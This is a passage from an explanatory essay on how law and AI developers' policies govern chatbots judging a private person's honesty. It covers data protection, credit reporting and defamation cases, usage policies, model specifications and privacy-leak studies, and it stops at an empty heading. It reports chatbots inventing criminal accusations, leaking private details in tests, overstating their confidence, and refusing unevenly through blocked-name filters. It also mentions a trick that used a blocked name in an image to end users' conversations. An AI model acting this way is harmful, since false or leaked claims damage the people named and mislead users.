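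The same reasoning would apply to a vendor that rated Reyes's honesty for an employer who nearly always followed the rating. Requiring a manager to approve each rating would make little difference if the manager never disagreed. The ruling doesn't cover the colleague's conversation, which isn't used to decide anything about Reyes's job.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a phone company had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer could demand an understandable explanation of how the system had used their data, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. A vendor that rated people with a language model might struggle to provide such an explanation, because the reasons a model writes may not be the ones that influenced its answer.

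### When a profile becomes a background report

The US Fair Credit Reporting Act covers information about a person's "character, general reputation, personal characteristics, or mode of living" as well as their finances. An AI-written profile that includes such information is a "consumer report" if it meets two further conditions. First, someone must use the information, expect to use it or have collected it to help decide whether the person qualifies for a job, credit, insurance or something similar. Second, the profile must come from a consumer reporting agency, which is a business that regularly gathers or evaluates information about people, usually for a fee, to supply such reports to others.

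The colleague's conversation with a chatbot meets neither condition. An employer whose own staff run a model over its own files probably produces no consumer report either, because no outside agency supplies one. But if the employer buys an AI profile of a job applicant from a company that compiles them from court records and social media, the Act very likely applies to both the employer and the company. An employer that asks a general chatbot to search the web for an applicant is a less clear case. The chatbot's developer gathers information and may charge for it, but can argue that its purpose is not to supply background reports.

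In January 2026, two job applicants sued Eightfold AI, whose software rates candidates for employers, arguing that its ratings are consumer reports covered by the Act. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, took a similar view of algorithmic scores for workers in 2024 but withdrew its guidance in 2025. The withdrawal did not change the Act, so courts can still agree with the applicants.

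Telling customers not to use a profile for hiring does not necessarily take it outside the Act. Spokeo, a people-search company, marketed its profiles to recruiters before adding such a notice in 2010. The FTC alleged that it did too little to stop recruiters from still using the profiles, and Spokeo paid $800,000 in 2012 to settle the case. PeopleFinders' similar warning about Stud or Dud will be more convincing if the company also turns away employers who try to use the service.

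If the Act applies, the subject gets much of the notice and chance to reply that Reyes lacks in the colleague's conversation. An employer must tell an applicant in a separate document that it may obtain a report, and must get her written permission. Before rejecting her because of the report, it must give her a copy and a summary of her rights. After rejecting her, it must tell her which agency supplied the report and how to dispute it.

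The agency must also follow reasonable procedures to make its reports as accurate as possible. It generally has 30 days to investigate a dispute, after which it must correct or delete anything it can't verify. It may not give an employer medical information unless the information is relevant to the job and the subject has specifically consented. For many jobs, it can't report arrests more than seven years old, though it can report convictions of any age.

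Under the Act, an agency that interviews a subject's acquaintances may not report a damaging remark unless it has tried to confirm the remark with a second source who has direct, independent knowledge, or the person interviewed is the best possible source. Someone who had only heard that Reyes was "difficult" would not qualify as that second source.

These protections are weaker in misconduct investigations. If Reyes's employer hired an outside firm to find out whether she had lied about the manager, it would not need her permission or have to show her the report before acting on it. It would have to give her a summary of the findings only if it took action against her, and it could keep the sources secret.

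### Banned and high-risk uses of AI

The EU's AI Act is the only one of these laws written specifically for AI. It applies to developers and organisations that deploy AI, but not to people who use it for purely personal purposes. The European Commission's official overview, *AI Act*, lists nine banned practices, eight of which have been illegal since February 2025.

One of these is social scoring, which means rating people by their social behaviour or personal traits in ways that affect how they are treated. The ban applies to private companies as well as governments. It covers only systems that evaluate people over a period of time and whose scores lead to harmful treatment that is unjustified, out of proportion to the person's behaviour, or in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from. One answer to the colleague about Reyes would not break this rule, but a company could easily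 break it by scoring its staff's trustworthiness from their medical histories and social media and then ignoring complaints from people with low scores.

The Act also bans AI that predicts whether someone will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits. It still allows AI to help a human assess whether someone was involved in a crime, provided the assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to the crime. This is close to the distinction between a verdict and a claim assessment, under which software could compare the manager's invoices with delivery records but could not name him as a likely fraudster because of his personality. The Commission interprets the ban as applying mainly to the police and to companies that act for them or have a legal duty to look for crime, so it may not cover ordinary workplace software.

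The EU also bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work from their faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons. An employer there couldn't use voice analysis like DateGuard.ai's to decide whether Reyes sounded anxious when she described the invoices.

Other uses are legal but "high-risk", which means developers must manage risks, test accuracy and design the system so that humans can oversee it. The European Union (2024) lists three police uses related to credibility: lie detectors, tools that evaluate the reliability of evidence, and tools that assess whether someone will offend or reoffend. It also lists lie detectors for border and immigration authorities, and systems that employers use to choose between applicants or to monitor and evaluate staff. A detective who asked a purpose-built model whether a complainant's evidence was reliable would be using a high-risk system,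 but the colleague would not be.

The high-risk rules do not apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act to delay them because technical standards and national enforcement bodies were not ready. The rules will apply to these uses from December 2, 2027, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

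Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), an AI system that its developer presents as suitable for almost anything, such as a general chatbot, counts as high-risk if high-risk uses are feasible and foreseeable. The developer can avoid this by excluding those uses clearly and consistently, but a line in the terms of service would not be enough if the developer's advertising promoted them. An employer that turned an ordinary chatbot into a tool for vetting staff could also take on a developer's duties. The guidelines are a draft and would not bind courts even in final form, but they give developers a reason to decide now whether their models should judge employees.

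### Invented accusations and defamation

If a chatbot tells an American employer that Reyes has a fraud conviction she doesn't have, her most obvious claim is for defamation. She would generally need to show that the output was a false statement of fact about her, that at least one other person received it, and that it harmed her reputation. She would also have to show fault. A private person usually needs to prove at least negligence, but a public figure must prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.

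Holmen would have had difficulty with the second requirement, because he put the question to ChatGPT himself. He feared that other people might read the same answer and think that "there is no smoke without fire", as he put it in the BBC article *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*. The GDPR's accuracy duty has no such requirement, which is one reason a data protection complaint suited him better.

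If the chatbot made the accusation up, its developer is the natural defendant. Section 230, a US law, usually protects websites from liability for what other people post, but Volokh and Bambauer argue in *Can AI Libel You?* that it does not protect a company from liability for text its own AI produced. The person who asked the chatbot can be liable too. If the colleague announced at a meeting that ChatGPT had found a fraud conviction, he would be making the accusation himself, and naming his source would not normally excuse him.

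### Fact and opinion

American law strongly protects opinion, and most verdicts on a person's character are at least partly opinion. But in *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990), the US Supreme Court explained that calling someone a liar, even with the preface "in my opinion", can imply that the speaker knows facts showing that the person lied. If those facts are false, the person can sue for defamation.

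Suppose a model told the colleague that Reyes was probably unreliable because she had once been in hospital and people found her difficult. Reyes would probably lose a defamation claim, because both facts are true and the colleague can see how little they prove. She would have a much better case if the model told the colleague that her record showed a pattern of false accusations, because that would imply facts that don't exist. Defamation law therefore discourages invented history more than unfair conclusions from real history, so a developer could avoid most lawsuits and still commit many testimonial injustices.

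English law has a similar defence of honest opinion, but it fails if the claimant shows that the defendant did not hold the opinion. This could be a problem for a developer, because nobody at the company has formed a view of Reyes.

### What disclaimers did in court

The developer won the first American case of this kind to reach a judgment. Frederick Riehl, a journalist, asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit involving a gun-rights group, and its summary falsely described the suit as accusing the radio host Mark Walters of embezzling money. Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia, and Judge Tracie Cason ruled against him in May 2025. Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* describes three independent reasons for the ruling: a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact, Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault, and he had no damages to recover.

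Disclaimers helped OpenAI with the first two. Riehl had seen its warnings that ChatGPT could make things up, and OpenAI could cite them as evidence that it had taken care. But Riehl was unusually well informed. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (Goldman, 2025) recounts that he knew the lawsuit was more recent than the model's information and established within 90 minutes that the accusation was false. The ruling is less reassuring for a developer if the reader is a colleague who already suspects Reyes and has no court file to check.

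Walters's lawyers had compared OpenAI to a neighbourhood gossip who says he doesn't know whether a story is true and then tells it anyway, according to Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* (2025). The comparison is a good one because people do act on gossip that comes with a warning, and a disclaimer on every answer doesn't help them identify which answers are wrong.

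The solar company Wolf River Electric says that its customers acted on a false AI summary. According to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*, sales staff noticed cancelled contracts in late 2024, and former customers explained that they had read in Google search results that the state attorney general had sued the company over deceptive sales. No government had ever sued it. The company sued Google in March 2025, joined by four of its officers, whom some of the AI summaries also named. Libertarian Guide's *Large Libel Models* adds that, according to the complaint, none of the pages Google cited contained the accusation. Google moved the case to federal court. If the company can prove that it lost those contracts because of the summaries, it will have what Walters lacked, which is evidence that people believed the false statement and that it caused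 harm.

The conservative activist Robby Starbuck has sued twice, the first time against Meta, after its chatbot falsely placed him at the January 6 riot at the US Capitol. Meta settled in August 2025 and hired him to advise it on political bias in its AI, according to *Google is fighting the defamation battle Meta caved on*. By that autumn, no American court had awarded damages for defamation by a chatbot.

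Starbuck then sued Google over 22 statements its AI tools had made about him, including invented sexual assault allegations. One of the statements was that he was an unacceptable risk to children because of a "confirmed criminal record". He has no such record. Google has not argued that any of the statements is true, but it asked the court to dismiss the case, partly because it warns users that its AI makes mistakes.

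The judge refused in July 2026. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Adams (2026) explained that the court had no evidence yet of what the warnings said or who had seen them, whereas the Georgia court had ruled on disclaimers after both sides had gathered evidence. She also noted that Delaware does not require proof that anyone believed the statements. Starbuck says he wrote to Google's lawyers about the problem before any of the 22 statements appeared, which could help him prove actual malice. Walters, by contrast, had offered no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known the answer to Riehl would probably be false.

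The ruling is only a first step. Delaware lets a case proceed if the plaintiff could conceivably win, so Adams had to assume that Starbuck's allegations were true. One of them is that Google's AI produced output stating that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Starbuck will need better evidence of that number at trial, because a chatbot that invents criminal records is not a reliable source for how many people it reached.

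A court in Munich, Germany, has been much less receptive to disclaimers. In 2026 it held Google liable for an AI summary that linked companies to an alleged fraud scheme. Google argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The judges replied that the summary was a self-contained statement and gave readers no sign that it might be unreliable, as Connor reported for the broadcaster DW. They were also influenced by how much Google's system had added. It had combined material from several sites into an account that none of them contained, according to PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation*. A similar summary appeared even after the companies had sent Google a formal warning. Google said it would appeal.

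If a chatbot invented a fraud conviction for Reyes, she would have some advantages over Walters. She is a private person, so she would not have to prove actual malice, and the colleague might well believe the answer. But she would first have to find out what the chatbot said, and the colleague has no duty to tell her.

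## What AI developers' rules say and how models behave

Few of these laws limit what the colleague may ask a chatbot about Reyes, so the answer he gets depends largely on AI developers' own rules. Developers write two main kinds. A usage policy sets out what customers may do with a model, and the company enforces it by warning people or cutting off their access. A behaviour specification describes how the model should respond, and the company trains the model to follow it. The colleague could therefore break a usage policy by asking a question that the model still answers.

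### Anthropic's ban on trust scores

Anthropic, which makes Claude, has had a rule against rating people's trustworthiness since at least September 2023. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) barred businesses from using Claude to rate people on how trustworthy they seemed or how they behaved socially. It made no exception for people who agreed to be rated. The policy in force in November 2026, Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, differs in several relevant ways.

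| Use | 2023 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trust scores | Businesses may not assign them. | Nobody may assign them "without notification or their consent". |
| Hiring and housing | Businesses may not automate these decisions. | Users may rely on Claude's recommendations if a qualified person reviews them and the people affected know about the AI. |
| Personal profiles | Businesses may not gather information on someone to track or target them. | Nobody may compile a dossier in order to harass, intimidate, surveil or harm someone. |
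| Police work | Police may use Claude only for back-office tasks and limited data analysis. | Nobody may use Claude to make or suggest police decisions, including whether to investigate. |

The ban on scores now applies to more people but forbids fewer scores, because it covers only those made "without notification or their consent." That phrase most naturally means that either notice or consent is enough, so an employer could rate its staff's honesty after putting a notice in the handbook, even if every employee objected. But another part of the policy permits analysis that people have agreed to, such as fraud screening on a bank account, which suggests that Anthropic may have meant to require consent. The difference matters a good deal because employees seldom have much power to refuse.

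The change to hiring and housing is smaller than it looks. The 2023 policy banned automated decisions but arguably let an employer read Claude's advice and then decide. Under the current policy, an employer that takes such advice must clearly disclose that it used AI, and the reviewer must have relevant training or experience and the authority to change the recommendation. These conditions also apply to evaluating a worker's behaviour. If Reyes's employer asked Claude whether to discipline her for a false accusation, it would have to tell her that it had used AI, but not what the AI had concluded about her.

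Anthropic exempts internal research and summaries that are not the final recommendation. A personnel officer could therefore ask Claude to summarize every complaint involving Reyes and then write the recommendation herself. The summary could still determine the outcome, for instance if it mentioned the earlier complaint but left out that nobody reached a finding on it.

The rule on dossiers depends on what the user intends. A cautious dater and a stalker could ask for the same information about the same man, and only the stalker would break the rule. Claude usually has only the user's account of their reasons. Anthropic is stricter about agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks such as browsing the web on a user's behalf. *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* prohibits using an agent to build profiles based on people's "protected attributes, sensitive characteristics, or personal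 circumstances", whatever the purpose. Using an agent to search for Reyes's psychiatric history and turn it into a profile would probably break this rule even if the colleague meant well.

The police rule affects people who report crimes because it prohibits a detective from asking Claude to suggest whether a complainant is believable enough to justify an investigation. The policy still allows police to use Claude for legal research and analysis, so the detective could probably ask what the law requires them to prove. Journalism is also exempt from this group of rules if it does not serve a banned purpose, so an editor could use Claude to check a source.

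### What covers a casual question

None of the specific rules clearly covers the colleague's question, because he wants an opinion in words rather than a score, has no say in whether Reyes keeps her job, and isn't compiling a dossier. That leaves Anthropic's general bans on harassment, on discrimination because of disability, and on misusing private information such as health data without permission. Repeating a rumour about a hospital stay might count as misuse, but the term is vague, and few people would think of a usage policy before asking such a question.

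The position changes if he asks for a rating out of ten, because nobody has told Reyes about the rating. This focus on scores makes more sense for companies than for a curious colleague. A company can store numbers, rank a thousand employees by them and set a cutoff for promotion, which is much harder to do with prose. For a colleague, the distinction is a little odd, since "probably unreliable" conveys about as much as a three.

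For a question like his, Claude's own training matters more than the usage policy. Anthropic describes the behaviour it wants in Claude's constitution, and the January 2026 version includes privacy among the values Claude should weigh when deciding how to help. It also asks Claude to consider whether the people who might be harmed have consented to the risk. Reyes has not consented, which is a reason for Claude to be careful with her medical history. But Claude has to balance these considerations, and Anthropic wrote no rule that settles whether Claude may call her unreliable.

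### OpenAI's privacy rule and its exception

OpenAI relies more on explicit rules. The 27 October 2025 version of its behaviour specification, the *Model Spec*, assigns each instruction a level of authority. Users can override lower-level instructions, but neither they nor outside developers can override "root" rules. One root rule bars models from responding to requests for private or sensitive information about people, even if that information is somewhere online.

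What counts as private depends partly on context. In OpenAI's examples, a model should give out the office phone number of the mayor of Toronto but not her personal one. It should also refuse to collect the home addresses and social security numbers of a company's employees. OpenAI also considers it a mistake to refuse to give the mayor's office number, so a model can't comply by declining every question about a named person. Under this rule, ChatGPT should decline if the colleague asks it to find out whether Reyes has ever been in a psychiatric hospital.

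A second root rule says models should comply with limited requests to "transform or analyze" material that the user supplies, even if the result would otherwise be too sensitive to produce. OpenAI lists tasks such as translating, summarizing and classifying. In its example, a user uploads a directory of former students, and the model should comply with a request for a spreadsheet of their names, class years and phone numbers.

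OpenAI reasons that someone who already has the material gains little from having a model reformat it, and could do the same with other tools. It also tells models to assume that users have the right to share what they upload. This assumption is understandable, because a model that demanded proof of permission before summarizing a letter would be close to useless for office work.

The reasoning works much less well for a medical record. Suppose the colleague gets hold of the discharge summary from Reyes's hospital stay and pastes it into ChatGPT. If he asks for a summary in plain English, the exception applies, and he learns little he couldn't have learned with a medical dictionary. If he asks whether the record shows that she is unreliable, he is asking for a judgment he doesn't already have. The new harm to Reyes would come from that judgment, which he could repeat at work without showing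 anyone the record.

OpenAI limits the exception. The model should use only what is in the user's material and must not add new disallowed content or infer missing parts of it. This limit applies only to content that OpenAI's rules already restrict. A verdict on Reyes's honesty arguably goes beyond the user's material, since no discharge summary contains one, but it is unclear whether an opinion about someone's honesty is "private or sensitive information". If it isn't, the model doesn't need the exception, and neither rule stops it from answering.

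The other rules in the document help only in limited ways. Models must not demean people because of a disability, which would rule out a sneering answer about bipolar disorder but not a polite one that reached the same conclusion. They should also avoid gratuitous negativity about individuals. In OpenAI's example, a user hates a coworker for typing slowly, and the model should sympathize with the user without mocking the coworker. Users can override this rule by explicitly asking for harsher treatment, as long as no other rule forbids it.

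OpenAI also tells models never to ask about a user's intentions in order to decide whether to refuse. ChatGPT should therefore not make the colleague explain why he wants to know about Reyes before helping him. It could still ask what the invoices show, because knowing that would improve its answer.

Another root rule protects information that a customer has entrusted to the model. If Reyes's employer gave an office chatbot access to personnel files, the chatbot should keep them confidential unless the employer has clearly allowed the chatbot to share them. The colleague shouldn't be able to get her medical leave records by asking. The rule doesn't protect Reyes from her employer, which supplied the files and can authorize their use.

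OpenAI's usage policies, revised the same month, are much blunter and prohibit evaluating or classifying individuals by their social behaviour or personal traits, including through social scoring. Read literally, this would cover the colleague's question as well as an employer's trust score, though OpenAI is very unlikely to intend to punish everyone who asks whether a friend is being honest. The specification has no matching instruction for the model, so the model may well answer the colleague even though the policy's literal wording prohibits his question.

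### The October 2026 version

OpenAI published a new version of the specification on 29 October 2026. It replaced the old chapter structure with five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimizing harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI says it wants models to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address. The colleague's question appears to be one of those situations.

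The new version of OpenAI's Model Spec gives privacy more prominence. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found that OpenAI now describes root rules partly as a way to prevent models from "exposing private personal information", while the earlier description put more weight on physical harm. Mowshowitz considers the change a mistake. The red lines that OpenAI promises never to cross stayed the same.

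OpenAI's Model Spec has a new section on how models use context, such as earlier conversations, saved memories and files. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, reports that under this section models should not use or mention something merely because it is available. OpenAI adopts the term "contextual integrity" from Nissenbaum, who developed the idea. In OpenAI's example, a woman who once told the model that she was pregnant later asks it to draft a message to her colleagues. The draft must not reveal the pregnancy.

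In that example, the model protects the user's own secret, whereas Reyes is someone the user is talking about. The same principle could still help her. Suppose the colleague mentions her hospital stay in March and asks for help with an email about the invoices in June. A model with memory should leave the stay out of the email. But if he raises the stay himself and asks what it shows about her honesty, he wants the model to use it. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases, and the pregnancy example fits that description.

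The value of care is more promising. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a Japanese news article comparing the new text with the August 2026 version, OpenAI now recognizes that a model's work affects the people who appear in it as well as the user. Models should follow the social and professional norms of the setting. In an accounts office, those norms would favour checking the invoices without bringing up a coworker's illness. A model trained on this principle would have a reason to consider Reyes even though she isn't its user.

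OpenAI also revised its rule on side effects, which are consequences of a model's actions beyond what the user asked for. A model now needs explicit and specific permission before causing side effects that harm other people more than social norms allow. This would matter if an agent helping the colleague decided to email its doubts about Reyes to the personnel department. But the permission comes from the user, so Reyes would have no say. OpenAI moved the rule from root level to a level that users can override.

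Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a default that models should approach questions objectively unless someone explicitly asks for a particular perspective. They should not infer such a request from what they think the user wants to hear. The colleague's choice of evidence suggests that he already doubts Reyes, but under this default a model should not treat that as a reason to agree with him.

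日本時事新聞 mentions no change to the privacy rule or to the exception for supplied material. A news article could easily leave out a minor edit, but it would probably have mentioned a new ban on judging private people's honesty. How a model responds to the colleague who pastes in a medical record therefore seems to depend on how well it applies general values such as care.

### What models do in practice

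OpenAI acknowledges, as it did in the 2025 version, that its models do not yet fully follow its specification. The size of the gap is harder to establish. *SpecEval* (2025), by Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, tested 16 models from six developers against more than 100 statements from the developers' published rules. Each developer's models judged whether answers from that developer's models complied, on the reasoning that a company's model should at least satisfy the company's own judge. The study found gaps in compliance of up to 20%.

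That figure covers rules of every kind, so it doesn't measure the chance that a model will mishandle a question about Reyes. A model might follow a rule about home addresses almost perfectly and do badly on one that requires judgment. The method could also miss failures, because a model and a judge from the same company may overlook the same problems.

Tests of whether models keep other people's secrets are closer to Reyes's situation. In *Can LLMs Keep a Secret?* (2023), Mireshghallah, Kim and colleagues built scenarios around Nissenbaum's theory. In some, people in a meeting discuss something private before another person joins, and the model then has to write a summary for the latecomer. GPT-4 revealed private information 39% of the time in situations where people would not have, and ChatGPT did so 57% of the time.

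Models may also break a norm that they state correctly when asked. For *PrivacyLens* (2024), Shao, Li and colleagues asked models whether sharing certain information would be appropriate, then had them write emails and messages as agents with access to it. The models did better on the questions than in the tasks. GPT-4 leaked sensitive information in 26% of cases and Llama-3-70B in 39%, even with instructions to protect privacy. These models are old, and newer ones may do considerably better. The results still show why a developer checking whether a model would disclose Reyes's hospital stay needs to give the model her file and a task and read what it writes, rather than rely on asking it.

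Instructions not to stigmatize mental illness also failed in Moore and colleagues' tests. In Lyu and colleagues' study of digital abuse, refusals varied widely between companies, so a person's protection depends partly on which chatbot someone uses against her.

Rules about evidence may be easier to check than rules about judgment. In its 2025 specification, OpenAI asks models to support personal data with citations when possible. A model that followed this instruction would have had trouble calling Holmen a murderer, because no source accused him of anything. But a citation helps only if it supports the claim, and Wolf River Electric says Google's links did not. A customer who saw the links may well have assumed that they did.

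These tests measured leaks, abusive requests and general compliance, but none of them asked models whether a named private person was honest. A developer could start by pasting the invented discharge summary into many conversations and asking for a translation in some, a trust score out of ten in others, and an opinion on the patient's honesty in the rest. If the model refused to give scores but readily offered opinions, the developer would know that it had learned to avoid rating people's honesty but not to avoid judging it.

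## Which refusal and hedging policies can be defended

If a model won't score Reyes's honesty but readily gives an opinion on it, its developer needs a more consistent policy. There are five main options. The model could refuse every question about a person's credibility, or refuse only for names on a list. It could give a verdict with a disclaimer, or assess the claim without judging the speaker. Or it could vary its answer depending on who is asking and why.

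### Refusing every question

A model that never discusses whether a named person can be believed won't repeat the office's prejudice about Reyes or give ten employers the same mistaken judgment. If it refuses in the same way for every name, nobody can infer anything about a person from the refusal.

Refusing hurts people who have good reasons to ask. A voter can't find out that a minister's budget figures were wrong, and the colleague is left with his suspicions about the hospital stay. The harm depends partly on how the model refuses. For *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), Li, Wang and colleagues sent 200 harmful requests to each of 16 models. About 70% of the refusals gave ethical reasons and 23% gave no reason, while 39% also offered some safer help. The colleague would benefit from that kind of help, such as advice on getting invoices checked, but not from a lecture. Earlier research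 that Li and colleagues cite found that people consider brief refusals more frustrating and less useful than ones that inform or redirect them.

The policy is also easy to evade. The colleague can leave out Reyes's name, ask whether a bookkeeper with bipolar disorder is likely to make false accusations, and apply the answer to her. To prevent this, a model would have to refuse general questions about mental illness and lying, including those from people trying to correct a prejudice.

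A small change in a rule's wording can greatly change how much a model withholds. *Who Is Talking to the Agent?* (Al-Ratrout, Sharmin and Barmaki, 2026) simulated conversations in which two characters shared a virtual room with an AI agent. Each character had four traits that came up in conversation and four that appeared only in a profile the agent could read. One character then asked the agent about the other. When the question concerned a trait that had not come up, the model Qwen3.6 revealed something from the profile 47.5% of the time. Telling it to use only what people had said aloud cut this to 24.4%. A stricter instruction, which called the profiles confidential and told the agent to say it didn't know when asked about anything unsaid, cut it to 8.8%.

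The strict wording also often stopped the agent from discussing traits the other character had openly shared. It answered 75% of questions about those traits with no privacy instruction, 61.5% with the milder one and only 20.5% with the strict one. The experiment used one mid-sized model, 120 questions and mostly harmless traits such as hobbies, so the percentages don't apply to questions about Reyes. But a developer that tests a privacy rule only on secrets would miss this problem, so it should also test the rule on questions the model ought to answer.

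### Blocking listed names

In late November 2024, ChatGPT users noticed that the name "David Mayer" ended their conversations with an error message. They soon found other names that did the same. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) lists Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza. A filter cut off the model's output when it contained one of these names.

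OpenAI didn't explain the list, but some of the people on it had reason to complain. Hood, an Australian mayor, threatened to sue in 2023 because ChatGPT had claimed he went to prison for bribery, when he had exposed the misconduct. OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements, and Ars Technica suggests that his may have been the first name it blocked. ChatGPT had also invented a sexual harassment scandal about Turley, a law professor, and cited a nonexistent newspaper article. Scorza, an Italian data protection expert, had asked OpenAI to delete his data, and Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* reports that OpenAI apparently responded by blocking his name. Zittrain, another law professor, had made no such demand and didn't know why he was on the list.

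OpenAI soon lifted the block on Mayer, explaining that one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake. At that point, conversations still ended when any of the other five names came up. According to noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025), OpenAI had also responded to an earlier complaint about a public figure's date of birth by saying it couldn't correct the date and could only block it in response to certain prompts. By contrast, web search stopped the false story about Holmen without blocking his name.

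A name block stops a chatbot from repeating a false accusation even if nobody knows how to correct the underlying model, so it is defensible as an emergency measure for a few days. It is crude as a lasting policy because it removes true statements along with false ones. For example, ChatGPT users couldn't read that Hood was a whistleblower. It also affects everyone who shares the name. A teacher with a student called David Mayer couldn't have used ChatGPT to sort a class list.

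People can also use name blocks against other users. The engineer Riley Goodside showed that an image with "David Mayer" in barely legible type could end a user's ChatGPT conversation without the user knowing why. A website owner could also keep ChatGPT from reading a page by putting a blocked name on it.

Some attempts to get around the filter failed, including asking ChatGPT to read the name backwards, according to 404 Media's *Not just David Mayer*. But the filter didn't apply to the version of OpenAI's models that software developers use, and a user could try another company's chatbot. Blocks also tend to help people who can threaten a lawsuit or attract attention, which Reyes can't easily do.

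### How a refusal can accuse someone

ChatGPT's blocked names quickly led to conspiracy theories, and one Reddit forum had five discussions of David Mayer. People wondered what he had done or what someone was hiding, because ChatGPT would talk about almost anyone else.

Suppose a model discusses most people but tends to refuse when it finds a serious allegation. Of 1,000 people, 50 face such allegations, and the model refuses to discuss 40 of them. It also refuses, by mistake, to discuss 19 of the other 950. Anyone who gets a refusal can infer a 68% chance that the person faces a serious allegation, compared with 5% before asking. The 19 people who face no such allegation come under suspicion, yet the model has made no false statement that they could ask the company to correct. If the model refused to discuss any of the 1,000, a refusal would leave the estimate at 5%.

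A commenter in the forum thread *Why does ChatGPT throw an error when outputting David Mayer* recommended "Glomarizing", or neither confirming nor denying, a term that comes from the *Glomar Explorer*, a secret CIA ship the agency refused to discuss. This works only if people get the same reply when there is nothing to hide. If a model tells the colleague that it doesn't judge whether private people are honest, it should give the same reply about the manager as about Reyes. It also shouldn't cite "sensitive allegations" as a reason for refusing, since the colleague would then learn that allegations exist.

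Uneven refusals can also protect powerful people. AP's *AI chatbots are at risk of spreading government restrictions on online speech* (2026) describes a study by Meta's Oversight Board, which found that Claude would write a pamphlet criticizing Donald Trump or King Charles III but not one criticizing the king of Thailand, the Saudi crown prince or China's leader. The study didn't cover credibility, but a model that followed the same pattern when asked about honesty would shield leaders whose own citizens may have trouble checking what they say.

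### Giving a verdict with a disclaimer

A hedge is a qualification or disclaimer attached to an answer. A developer might let its model call Reyes "probably unreliable" and add that it could be wrong. This gives the colleague the opinion he asked for. The disclaimer may also help the developer in court, as disclaimers helped OpenAI against Walters, but it helps Reyes much less.

In *Incrimination Through Innuendo* (1981), the psychologist Daniel Wegner and colleagues tested how people react to hedged accusations. They showed readers headlines about candidates for public office that made an accusation outright, turned it into a question, such as whether a candidate had links to the Mafia, denied it, or were neutral. Outright accusations left the worst impression, but questions did almost as much damage, and even denials left a somewhat worse impression than neutral headlines. Questions still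 had an effect when their source had low credibility.

Swann, Giuliano and Wegner (1982) argued in *Where Leading Questions Can Lead* that observers treat a leading question as evidence for what it implies, because they expect the questioner to have grounds for asking. Hints are also hard to correct. In three experiments, *The continued influence of implied and explicitly stated misinformation in news reports* found that corrections worked much less well when an article had implied something false than when it had stated it. This wasn't because readers doubted the correction. A model that mentions "possible concerns about her reliability" may therefore do damage that a later correction won't fully repair.

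Hedges still have some effect. In *Rape Rumors*, people read about an increase in sexual assaults at an unfamiliar college. Readers who were told it was a rumour, or a rumour that had been denied, were more concerned than a control group but less concerned than readers who were told it was fact. People may react differently to a rumour about one person, but the pattern matches Wegner's.

The standard warnings on chatbots seem particularly weak. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) cites a randomized trial whose title states that "ChatGPT can make mistakes" warnings fail. In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) asked 52 people to rate short passages about finance, medicine and AI. Their average trust was 3.94 out of 5, and making the disclaimer more prominent did not significantly change how much they thought it had influenced them. One person trusted the AI more because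 the disclaimer made it seem aware of its limits. Todkar's study is weak evidence because the sample was small and even people who saw no disclaimer rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5.

Hedges about a particular answer can work better. In a 2024 experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, 404 people answered medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers included phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less often and got more questions right, though they still accepted some wrong answers. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance.

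Such a hedge helps only if the model uses it when it is likely to be wrong. Research reviewed in *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) suggests that models hedge too little because they are biased toward helpful, decisive answers. In one study, models reported an average confidence of 94% regardless of how good their explanations were. Another found that models were less likely to explain probabilities when the situation was severe or the user sounded anxious. Someone frightened of a former partner might therefore be less likely to be told how uncertain an answer is. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) indicates that the problem also occurs in languages other than English.

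An asker can also remove the hedge. The colleague can demand a one-word answer, or tell the office that ChatGPT called Reyes unreliable and leave out the disclaimer. This makes a verdict with a disclaimer hard to defend when it is about a private person.

### Assessing the claim

A claim assessment directs the colleague to the invoices and gives him no verdict on Reyes to repeat at work. Other people can also check the assessment. If the model wrongly says that two invoices with the same number prove fraud, an accountant can correct the mistake, but a judgment like "she seems unreliable" is hard for anyone to correct.

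It takes more effort from the asker, who may lack access to the records or time to look at them. It can also insinuate. If the model asks whether Reyes was taking her medication, the colleague may assume the model has a reason to ask. And if it says that "no independent evidence supports her account" when nobody has looked for any, he may think someone looked and found nothing.

Users can try to turn an assessment of a claim back into a verdict on the person. The colleague might ask the model to assess the claim "Dana Reyes is a liar", or ask about each rumour separately and combine the answers himself. The model can deal with the first by assessing only claims about particular events, such as whether a supplier delivered the goods. It can't fully prevent the second, but it can at least explain in each answer how little the rumour proves.

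### Varying the answer by asker

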